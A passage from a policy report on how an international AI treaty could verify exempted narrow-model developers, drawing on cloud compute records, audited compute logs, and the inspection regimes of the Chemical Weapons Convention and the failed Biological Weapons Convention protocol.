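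The government has since used export controls to address the problem. These restrict shipments of advanced chips to China, but they did not generally stop a Chinese company from using the same chips over the internet. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the law covers the export and transfer of items, and a chip in a Southeast Asian data centre does not move when someone in China rents it.

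Several measures in 2026 tried to close this gap:

- A January rule allowed some chip sales to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and remote-access safeguards among its conditions. Exporters must also name intended remote users in China and seven other places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.
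- The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports, and the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July.
- The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).
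- A November rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) states that it took effect on November 19, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

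Freshfields thought the Remote Access Security Act might pass as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to that bill, led by a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

The November rule effectively makes data centres find out where their customers' parent companies are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule's application depends on the customer's nationality, so it would treat a Chinese protein lab and a Chinese chatbot company with the same contract the same way. A treaty body would want a rule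 that ignored nationality and distinguished the protein lab from the chatbot company.

### From chip-hours to a limit on FLOP

A provider's billing records are enough to show that most small customers have not trained a large model. The number of chips, the rental time and the chips' top speed together set an upper limit on the work a customer can have done:

maximum FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × top speed in operations per second

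Suppose a biotech startup rents 64 H100s for ten days. That makes 64 × 240 = 15,360 chip-hours. At an H100's top speed in FP8, the limit is:

15,360 × 3,600 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The startup cannot have trained a model with 10^24 FLOP on these chips. The real total is probably much lower. At half the top speed, it would be 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.7 × 10^22 if the startup used the slower 16-bit format. The chips may also have been idle for part of the time or run a simulation instead of training a model.

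By the same formula, a run of 10^22 FLOP needs at least 1,400 H100-hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs at least 140,000. A treaty body that used the MIRI draft's thresholds could ignore every customer below 1,400 hours. None of these customers would trigger a false alarm, which is a large advantage when nearly all developers are honest.

Above the limit, the records prove much less. A university that used 200,000 chip-hours in a year might have trained one large model or several hundred small ones. Network traffic would help distinguish the two, because chips training one model together exchange data constantly, while chips running separate jobs exchange very little. The limit also applies only to the chips on the bill, so the treaty body would have to add up each developer's rentals from all providers. The checks on beneficial owners would make that possible.

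### What the provider cannot see

Without reading a customer's files, a provider can observe the type of chip, the hours of use, the traffic between chips, the amount of data going in and out, the memory in use and the power draw. None of these directly shows what the data is about or what the model is for.

The amount of data a customer uploads is weak evidence of what kind of model it is training. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 1.4 trillion tokens of distinct protein sequences, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes at one byte per amino acid. Ten trillion tokens of ordinary text, at roughly four bytes each, would fill 40 terabytes. A customer who declared a protein sequence model and uploaded 40 terabytes would therefore need to explain the excess. But a company that trains on microscope images of cells could easily upload far more than that, so upload size is useful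 evidence only in certain fields.

Researchers have tried for some years to identify computing jobs from such signals, mostly to help data centres run more efficiently. In 2021 a group at MIT released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a large collection of monitoring logs from a university cluster. A later challenge, based on this dataset, gave participants labelled jobs and asked them to identify the type of neural network from about a minute of readings, such as chip utilisation, memory and power. Standard classifiers identified most of the jobs correctly.

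However, the labels in the challenge were network architectures, such as image classifiers, the language model BERT and several graph networks that chemists use for molecules. A classifier trained on these labels could pick out the chemistry models by their architecture, without having learned anything about chemistry. Protein models such as ProtBERT use BERT's architecture, so they would belong under the same label as BERT. No published experiment appears to separate a biology model from a language model of the same architecture using only these signals.

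A provider might be able to tell from memory use that a small model is a language model. A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, and its output layer needs a set of weights for every token. Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, while the protein model ESM-2 has one of 33. Giving the 652-million-parameter ESM-2 a vocabulary the size of Gemma-2's would add about 330 million weights, or about 50% more, and that might well show up in memory use. But in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the output layer's weights are only about 4% of the total. A provider would see a slightly larger model and could not tell why, so memory use would be least informative for large models, which a treaty body would worry about most.

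More recent work treats much of this as unsolved, even with special equipment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered sensors that would measure power and devices that would record traffic between chips. Their open problems include checking from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and predicting how much power a given job should draw. In their scheme, the developer would declare its models, data and code, and the devices would help confirm the declaration. They don't expect anyone to work out the content of an undeclared job from the signals alone.

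Power readings can also be used more simply, to check chip-hours. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the startup's 64 chips would use at most about 19,200 kilowatt-hours in ten days. A much lower reading would suggest that the chips were idle for part of that time. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that energy readings could give a reasonable approximation of the FLOP a data centre has performed, but warn that coarse readings may catch only large violations.

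### Audited logs of how companies use their chips

If outsiders cannot tell what a job is for, the developer could record its purpose and let an auditor check the record. Two proposals from November 2026 develop this idea for frontier companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that nearly any attempt to slow AI development depends on knowing what companies do with their chips. An auditor would have to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips, which is the completeness claim again.

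In the procedure described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person responsible. For research jobs, the log also points to the code and datasets. The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that make its AI more capable and those that don't, and estimates how much of its computing power was idle. In one example, 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it counts as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the breakdown.

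Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would work against a company that wanted to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even in that case. The figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has built yet, so it may well be optimistic.

The entry for code and datasets is the most useful part of the log for a treaty body, because it covers what a cloud provider cannot see. An auditor could open the dataset behind a large job and check whether it held protein data or web pages. The log's division of jobs into capabilities and other research would have to change, since a protein lab spends most of its time making its models more capable. The new categories might be work within the exempted developer's field and everything else. Dean and Larsen admit that their division is hard to define and has many edge cases, and the new division would probably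 be no easier.

Small developers could manage the logging but probably not the disclosures and audits. Shared clusters commonly use scheduling software that already records who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. Adding the dataset and any parent model would take a minute or two per job. But if each two-weekly disclosure took four hours, a lab would spend 104 hours a year on them, about 5% of one employee's time, and would also have to pay an auditor. A sample of 30 projects could include everything a six-person lab was working on. A yearly summary, with audits only for developers that use more than a set number of chip-hours, would be much more proportionate.

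### Machines that developers own

Cloud reporting does not cover a developer that trains on its own chips, which is the largest gap in the method. Some companies and universities have large clusters of their own. Recursion, an American drug-discovery company, completed a cluster called BioHive-2 in 2024 with 504 H100s. Eli Lilly announced a larger Nvidia system in October 2025, with 1,016 of the newer B300 chips. In 2024, Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s for academic research.

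The MIRI draft's assumptions, FP8 precision and half of the theoretical speed, show how quickly such a machine could reach the draft's limits. For BioHive-2:

504 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (5.0 × 10^17) ≈ 2.0 million seconds, or 23 days

The table gives the same calculation for the other clusters, using a top FP8 speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second for the B300.

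| Cluster | Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest cluster outside the draft's register | 16 H100s | 7 days | 2 years |
| Princeton | 300 H100s | 9 hours | 39 days |
| BioHive-2 | 504 H100s | 6 hours | 23 days |
| Eli Lilly | 1,016 B300s | 1 hour | 5 days |

An exempted developer's own computing power can be large. Recursion could train a model on the scale of ESM3 in under a month, and Eli Lilly could do it in a week, without renting any chips. Both companies have ordinary reasons to own their chips, and a treaty that exempted drug discovery would presumably let them keep them. But the same chips could train a general language model of the same size just as quickly.

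Baker and colleagues limit their methods to thousands of chips in use for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. BioHive-2 is well below that scale, and so is a 23-day run on it. A treaty that banned runs above 10^24 FLOP would need methods for machines like BioHive-2, which Baker and colleagues chose not to consider. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, as in some of the other proposals, BioHive-2 would need more than 60 years to reach it, so the lack of such methods would hardly matter.

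The treaty body could at least find out that these machines exist. Nvidia and its distributors know where they delivered the chips, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. At the price the MIRI drafters used, 504 H100s cost about $16 million, and a company would find it hard to hide such a purchase from both the sellers and the banks, although second-hand chips would be harder to track.

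Staff could also report violations. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million after reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Such rewards might work at a drug company with thousands of employees, but are less likely to work at a startup, where the only people who know about a secret project may be the company's owners.

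Neither source would show what an openly owned machine had been training. Audited logs could, but an error of 6% is large for a machine like BioHive-2. Over a full year's use, that error would equal 22 days of the whole cluster's time, almost enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. On Eli Lilly's system, it would be enough for four such runs. An auditor would therefore need to look closely at any long job that used most of the chips, and compare its log entry with the data and model files on the company's disks.

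## Spot inspections: how ordinary chemical plants are checked under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Because a treaty body could not search every exempted developer's disks, it would have to visit a few developers each year and leave the rest unsure whether they were next. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected ordinary chemical factories this way since 2000. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 member states and bans making or keeping chemical weapons. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, and most OPCW inspections now take place at civilian sites.

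Nearly all of these factories are lawful, and there are far more of them than the OPCW can visit. Its inspectors look for the rare site that makes something forbidden. A body checking exempted AI developers would face a similar problem.

### Which plants a government must declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas that have little or no use outside weapons, while those in Schedules 2 and 3 have more civilian uses. Most chemical plants make nothing on any schedule, but some have equipment that could make scheduled chemicals. The convention calls these "other chemical production facilities", and Part IX of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the rules for them.

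A government must declare any site that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant that makes an organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so such a plant already does some chemistry relevant to weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Routine inspections start at 200 tonnes for both kinds of plant, so a site whose only product is 100 tonnes of a phosphorus compound must be declared but is not routinely inspected.

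The short declaration gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and production in broad ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The government doesn't have to name the chemicals. It updates the list once a year. A form that took an AI developer two hours to complete would cover about as much.

In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) gives the number of facilities of each type and the time inspectors spent on them:

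| Type of facility | Declared | Open to inspection | Visits in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 8.3 |

At this rate, inspectors would need 32 years to visit each of the other chemical production facilities once. They usually visit a Schedule 1 facility every two or three years, and they stay longer. An AI treaty could use similar tiers, with frequent visits to a drug company that can train a model on the scale of ESM3 in a week and very few to a university lab with three servers.

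### Five days' notice and 24 hours on site

The OPCW must give the government at least 120 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at one of these other facilities. The visit may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and inspectors may visit the same site no more than twice a year.

The inspectors check that the site's activities match its declaration and that it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. They concentrate on the plants that produce the declared chemicals. At these plants, the host government can use managed access, rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host protects trade secrets. Inspectors need the government's agreement to see other parts of the site or to read its records.

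Inspectors may also take samples and analyse them on site. If a question remains unresolved, they can send samples to an outside laboratory, again only with the government's agreement. Sampling is rare. Six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved it, down from 11 of 241 in 2015, and none did in 2021 or 2022.

The rule on records would badly weaken an AI treaty if copied into it. A chemical inspector can learn a lot from the reactors, raw materials and safety equipment without reading any records, but in an AI laboratory almost everything of interest is a record, including the training data, code, job logs and weights. A treaty body would need a firm right to see at least some of these, and drug companies would probably resist it, as they did in earlier negotiations over biological weapons.

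### What the visits cost

The OPCW (2025) set its budget for 2026 at €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. The budget does not give a price per visit, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. All OPCW inspections and special missions in 2024 took 3,530 inspector-days. If the verification budget for 2026 paid for the same number, each would cost about €9,400:

€33.2 million ÷ 3,530 ≈ €9,400 per inspector-day

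€9,400 × 8.3 ≈ €78,000 per visit

This average includes the cost of headquarters staff who process declarations, so one additional visit would probably cost much less. The OPCW also saves on travel by sending a team to more than one site per trip, which it did 54 times in 2024.

At €78,000 each, 50 visits a year to AI developers would cost about €3.9 million. An international organisation could afford that, but €78,000 would be a lot to spend on checking a startup whose model cost $10,000 to train. The estimate leaves out the developer's time. If two employees of a six-person lab spent a week preparing for inspectors and escorting them, the lab would lose a third of that week's work.

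The number of inspections has depended on circumstances largely unrelated to the risk. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. The number rose to 200 by 2024, and the budget provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) argued that member states should regard 241 as a return to the earlier level rather than an increase.

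Funding for these inspections is now in doubt. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The shortfall of about €21 million is roughly twice the estimated cost of all 137 inspections of other chemical production facilities in 2024. An AI treaty would probably depend on the same few large contributors, including governments whose companies it would inspect.

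### What the inspectors have found

Inspectors found no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about whether a site complies, in the 200 industry inspections in 2024. In eleven inspections, they found issues that needed further attention. In 108, they recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Declaration errors also led inspectors to three sites that were not subject to inspection.

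Inspectors found something to correct in the paperwork on more than half of the visits, and they never found a weapon. Discrepancies are also common in trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which both the exporting and the importing country report to the OPCW. Of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies between the countries' declarations. Comparing cloud providers' reports with AI developers' declarations could produce many mismatches too. Most would probably be honest mistakes, and somebody would have to sort through them.

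A year of inspections without findings does not rule out dozens of violators. Suppose that inspectors always recognise a violation and that the 137 visits were a simple random sample. If 2.2% of the 4,441 sites, or almost 100, were violating the convention, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding nothing (0.978^137 ≈ 0.05). There is no reason to think the true number is near that, and many years of clean results make it less likely. But an AI treaty body could not conclude from one year without findings that every developer was complying.

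### How the OPCW chooses plants

The convention requires the OPCW to choose sites at random, weighted by a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals by member states. The states have never agreed how their proposals should count, so the OPCW uses only the first two factors. For that reason, it still described its method as interim in 2023.

*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay, 2015) describes how the method for selecting plants developed. At first, a computer picked a country, with the same chance for each, and then picked a plant in that country. A country's only plant was therefore a thousand times more likely to be picked than any given plant in a country with a thousand. In 2008 the OPCW switched to a single draw that takes account of how many plants a country has and how relevant they are.

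The relevance score comes from the declaration. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) defines it as:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of organic chemical plants on the site.
- M depends on the site's yearly production. It is 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes, 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and 1 again for anything larger.
- G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product. By the standard trade codes that the OPCW uses, soap and perfume get 1, while medicines and pesticides get 7.
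- P is 7 if any plant makes a chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and otherwise 1.
- A is 1 unless the site has had an inspection in the past ten years. In that case it is the number of years since then, divided by ten.

For example, a pesticide maker with five plants that together produce 500 tonnes a year, some of it containing phosphorus, scores 5^1.5 × 1 × 7 × 7 × 1, or about 548. A single plant that produces 50,000 tonnes of industrial alcohol a year scores 1, so it is far less likely to be inspected even though it produces a hundred times as much.

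The difference makes sense because a very large plant usually runs continuously with equipment built for one product, so making a nerve agent there would mean rebuilding much of it. A small batch plant makes one product for a few weeks, cleans its vessels and moves on to the next. Its equipment often resists corrosion, its staff are used to toxic materials, and a few tonnes of a nerve agent, enough for a serious weapon, would be a small part of its yearly output. The declaration doesn't cover whether a plant works in batches, so the score relies on rough substitutes such as the number of plants and the type of product. The OPCW set the values of G using what its inspectors had seen on earlier visits.

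Compute has the same weakness as tonnage. TxGemma's fine-tuning took far less compute than ESM3's training, but an inspector looking for general abilities should give TxGemma higher priority because it was fine-tuned from a general-purpose model.

### The three pools and the cap on each state

Under the 2008 method, the OPCW still sent many inspectors to plants of little interest. Since 2012 it has divided each country's uninspected plants into thirds by score. The top thirds of all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. The OPCW sets aside some visits for plants it has inspected before. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to plants in pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C, so every plant has some chance of being inspected.

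The reform helped less than planned. The OPCW had expected 54% of visits to go to plants scoring 100 or more. According to its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), these plants made up 22% of all inspectable sites and got 40% of the visits planned for 2022. One reason for the shortfall is that each country has a top third, even if all its plants are harmless, and about one in seven plants in pool A scored below 10. The score also had little influence within a pool. High-scoring plants made up 37% of pool A and received 42% of its visits.

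Weighting by country also shifts inspections away from the most relevant plants. Half of a plant's chance within a pool comes from its country's "geographical points", which are one plus half the square root of the number of plants the country has in the pool. A country with 4 plants gets 2 points, and one with 400 gets 11. For this half of the calculation, each plant in the country with 4 has about 18 times the chance of a plant in the country with 400.

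The convention also caps the number of inspections each country can receive in a year. The maximum, for Schedule 3 and other chemical production facilities combined, is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 sites can receive 8 inspections. The limit of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so a country with 1,000 could have at most 2% of them inspected in a year. In 2022 the cap shifted some inspections from large chemical-producing countries to others. Asian countries had 59% of the inspectable sites and 51% of the planned inspections.

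A cap like this reassures governments that the treaty body will not single them out, but it would work poorly for AI because so many developers are in the United States and China. Suppose one country had 600 of 1,000 exempted developers. With 50 visits a year and a maximum of 20 per country, a developer there would face a 3.3% annual chance of a visit, while one elsewhere would face 7.5%. A violator could therefore lower its risk of inspection by operating in the country with the most developers.

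### The chance of catching a violator

The probability that random visits will reach at least one violator follows from counting. Let there be N declared sites, v violators and n visits a year, each to a different site. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N. The number of choices that miss every violator is C(N − v, n), because all n sites must come from the honest ones. So:

chance of visiting at least one violator = 1 − C(N − v, n) ÷ C(N, n)

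With a single violator, this simplifies to n ÷ N. The inspectors must also recognise the violation when they see it. If q is the chance that they do, the yearly chance of catching the violator is q × n ÷ N.

With 1,000 developers and 50 visits a year, the chance of catching a violator is 5% a year if inspectors recognise every violation at the developers they visit (q = 1). If the treaty body makes a fresh draw each year, the chance over five years is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). If inspectors recognise only half of the violations, the chance falls to 2.5% a year and about 12% over five years. The OPCW's 137 visits a year across 4,441 sites would give about 3% a year and 15% over five years, even with perfect inspectors, if every site were equally likely to be chosen.

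With ten violators instead of one, the treaty body would have a 40% chance each year of visiting at least one. Each violator would still have only a 5% chance of being visited, and on average the visits would reach one violator every two years. The treaty body could use the 40% figure to estimate how soon it would learn that violations were happening, but a company considering a violation will care about its own 5% risk.

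The treaty body could raise a developer's chance of being inspected within five years from 23% to 25% by visiting every developer once before visiting any again. But a developer inspected in the first year would then know it was safe from inspection for the next 19 years. The OPCW avoids this by setting aside some visits for plants it has already inspected. It reserved 5% of visits for them until 2011 and 20% in 2015.

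Whether 5% is enough depends largely on the penalty. If a violation is worth $1 million to a company and the yearly chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $20 million for the company to lose money on average. At 2.5%, it must exceed $40 million. A large drug company has that much to lose, as well as its exemption and reputation, but a startup with a few months of cash left does not, and a larger fine wouldn't help because the startup can't pay more than it owns.

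The chance of catching a violator rises only in proportion to the number of visits. Even perfect inspectors would need 500 visits a year, at a cost of about €39 million, to have a 50% chance of catching a single violator. If they detected only half the violations at the sites they visited (q = 0.5), they would have to visit all 1,000 developers every year, which would cost about €78 million, nearly the whole OPCW budget. Improving the inspectors' tests may well be cheaper than adding visits.

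The formula doesn't determine how high the chance should be. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty and how much access for possible spies each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

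One clear advantage of spot inspections for honest developers is that they produce few false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 50 visits would wrongly flag only two or three developers, and inspectors could clear up many of these cases before leaving.

### Sending more inspectors where the risk is higher

A treaty body can also improve its odds by visiting some developers more often than others. The OPCW's 2022 figures illustrate the effect of moderate weighting. If 220 of the 1,000 developers count as high-risk, matching the OPCW's 22%, and they get 40% of the 50 visits, each has a 20 ÷ 220 = 9.1% chance of a visit each year, compared with 30 ÷ 780 = 3.8% for each of the other 780.

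The table compares this with equal treatment and with a stronger weighting. It assumes that inspectors recognise every violation. The last two columns give the average yearly chance of catching a violator, depending on how likely the violator is to be in the high-risk group.

| Visits to the 220 high-risk developers | Chance for each of them | Chance for each of the others | If 60% of violators are high-risk | If 10% of violators are high-risk |
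| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 of 50 (no weighting) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 of 50 (the OPCW's share in 2022) | 9.1% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| 40 of 50 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 11.4% | 3.0% |

With its weighting, the OPCW has a 38% chance over five years of catching a violator in the high-risk group and an 18% chance of catching one outside it. Without weighting, the chance would be 23% for both.

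Weighting improves the average only if violators are more common in the high-risk group. Weighting makes the average worse if the score is a poor guide, or if violators learn how the score works and make themselves look harmless. That is a good reason to copy the OPCW's practice of keeping some visits for the lowest pool.

An AI treaty could calculate its score from facts already in a register, such as how many chips a developer owns, whether its model has a general-purpose parent, and how much ordinary text the model was trained on. A general-purpose parent might multiply the score by seven, as phosphorus does for a chemical plant. The values would be guesses at first, and the treaty body could correct them as inspectors learned which developers were worth inspecting.

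However, a company could also lower its score by leaving a general-purpose parent off its form, so the treaty body should add cloud records and chip sales to the calculation.

### Undeclared sites and the inspection nobody has requested

The formula covers only sites on the list, so the treaty body cannot find an undeclared site by choosing sites from that list at random, however many visits it makes.

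The convention's remedy is the challenge inspection, which a member state can demand if it suspects another of a violation. As the American Chemical Society explains, inspectors can carry it out at any location in any member state. The convention's drafters expected it to back up the routine visits. But no state requested one between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

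In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. Iran denied this, and the United States never asked for an inspection. One likely reason is that a request is a public accusation against another government. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The request might also provoke one in return.

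The OPCW explains this differently, saying that the procedure dates from another political era and that states have preferred to ask for missions designed for the case at hand. It has run such missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, mostly after someone had used or threatened to use a toxic chemical. These missions work less well as a model for AI, because an undeclared training run leaves no victims to prompt an investigation.

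Practical problems could also delay an inspection team that has to arrive before the evidence disappears, though they don't explain why nobody has requested an inspection. By May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had given it no information on the radio frequencies they could use. Inspectors can normally serve for only seven years, so the organisation keeps losing experienced people, although it has been able to rehire some of them since November 2024.

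Syria's case shows that undeclared activities can come to light without a challenge inspection. From 2014, a special OPCW team questioned the Syrian government about gaps and contradictions in its declaration. Syria amended the declaration 20 times and added a weapons production facility, four research facilities and six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. After ten years, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still open, and the OPCW concluded that the declaration was still not accurate or complete.

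A procedure that requires one government to accuse another would be even less likely to be used against exempted AI developers, since few governments would start a diplomatic dispute over a six-person startup. It would make more sense to let the treaty body order a visit on its own authority, for example when a cloud provider's records show a large undeclared training run.

### Where models differ from chemical plants

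Chemical inspections can work with five days' notice because the owner cannot move the plant. The owner can clean the pipes and hide documents, but the reactors remain, and traces of a chemical may stay in the equipment or the drains. By contrast, a developer with an ordinary gigabit connection could copy TxGemma's 54 gigabytes of weights to another country in about seven minutes and delete them even faster.

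A training run is also short, at 23 days for 10^24 FLOP on Recursion's BioHive-2. If the run left no evidence behind, an inspector would have to arrive during it to detect it. For a developer with a 5% chance of a visit each year, the chance of a visit during those 23 days is about 0.3%. With five days' notice, the developer could stop the run before the inspector arrived.

The list of sites would also be harder to maintain. Inspectable facilities in the table's last row increased by less than 4% in nine years, from 4,278 in 2015 to 4,441 in 2024. Developers publish about 800 new biology models every year, and a lab can move from its own chips to a cloud provider in an afternoon.

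A violation would also be harder to remedy fully with AI models than with chemical weapons plants. The OPCW has certified that all 97 declared chemical weapons production facilities have been destroyed or converted to peaceful use. If inspectors found forbidden weights on a company's server, they could watch the company delete them, but nobody could certify that no other copies existed.

An AI treaty would therefore have to make developers preserve the kind of evidence that remains in a chemical plant without anyone keeping it. It could require them to keep job logs and earlier versions of their models for two years, the same period as in the US cloud proposal. A gap in the logs would itself be a violation, and inspectors could look for gaps by comparing the logs with rental records and electricity bills, which the developer cannot delete. Inspectors could then uncover the 23-day run during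 a visit at any time in the following two years, not only while it was under way.

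## Inspecting drug companies: the biological weapons protocol that failed in 2001

Many inspections under an AI treaty would take place at drug companies, and the American drug industry has already opposed a plan for similar visits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections and has no organisation like the OPCW. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have sent inspectors to biological laboratories and production plants. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

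The inspectors would have faced much the same problem as an AI treaty body. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, just as the chips that train a protein model can also train a chatbot. The Soviet Union and Iraq both hid weapons programmes behind seemingly lawful commercial work, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a plan that CSIS, a Washington think tank, drew up with experts from the American drug and biotechnology industries.

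### The study of 21 measures

In 1991 the convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, which Pearson (1997) lists in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*. Twelve measures, including declarations, satellite images and monitoring of scientific publications, need no access to a site. The other nine take place on site and include interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts compared the measures on six criteria, including cost, ability to separate forbidden work from permitted work, and risk to trade secrets.

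The members concluded in 1994 that some combinations of these measures could provide useful information. According to one of the group's papers, an audit of a site's records is more useful if inspectors can also interview the staff, look at the equipment and take samples, because they can then check whether the findings agree.

The British government later argued that counting germs and equipment alone would not strengthen the convention, because inspectors have to judge whether a site's account of its work is plausible. Counting would be more useful to an AI inspector, because the number of chips and the hours they ran limit how large a model a developer can have trained, whereas the number of fermenters reveals little about what has been grown in them. But to find out whether the model is narrow, the AI inspector would also have to check the developer's account against its data, code and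 logs.

### How the protocol would have worked

By 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page draft with square brackets around the disputed wording. Their chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text in late March, according to Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. The compromise text was 218 pages long.

The protocol would have required each government to declare certain sites every year, including those involved in biodefence or work with listed dangerous agents. It would not have required an inventory of every biological site, and its negotiators tried to make sure that nobody would have to declare trade secrets.

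An international organisation would then have made "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. The visits were meant to check that declarations were accurate and to deter anyone from using a declared site as cover. One of the earlier drafts described in *Visits* (Pearson, 1999) provided for 140 visits of all kinds a year, two-thirds (about 93) of them random. Another would have spread the random visits across many types of site over five years, limited the number any country or facility could receive, and kept the timing unpredictable.

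If a declaration was unclear, the organisation would first have sent the government a written question and then held a meeting. It would have made a clarification visit only if the meeting did not settle the matter. Investigations would have been for suspected violations. A state would have needed evidence to request one, and the organisation's Executive Council would have had to vote for it to go ahead.

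Some of the disputes over these visits could easily recur with AI. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and other states proposed that governments could also invite the organisation to give technical help. If it received more invitations than planned, it would have to cut the random visits. Pearson noted that nothing would have stopped them from falling to zero. An AI treaty body could face the same problem if hundreds of universities wanted help registering their models, so it should have a separate budget for random visits.

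Another option would have allowed random visits only at biodefence sites and laboratories with the highest level of containment. Pearson expected declarations from all other sites to become less accurate, because their owners would know that nobody would check. This is a good argument against excluding even six-person AI labs from spot inspections, although the visits could be very rare.

### Why the United States rejected the text

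Ambassador Donald Mahley announced the decision in Geneva on 25 July 2001. He told the other delegations that no changes to the text would make it acceptable (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

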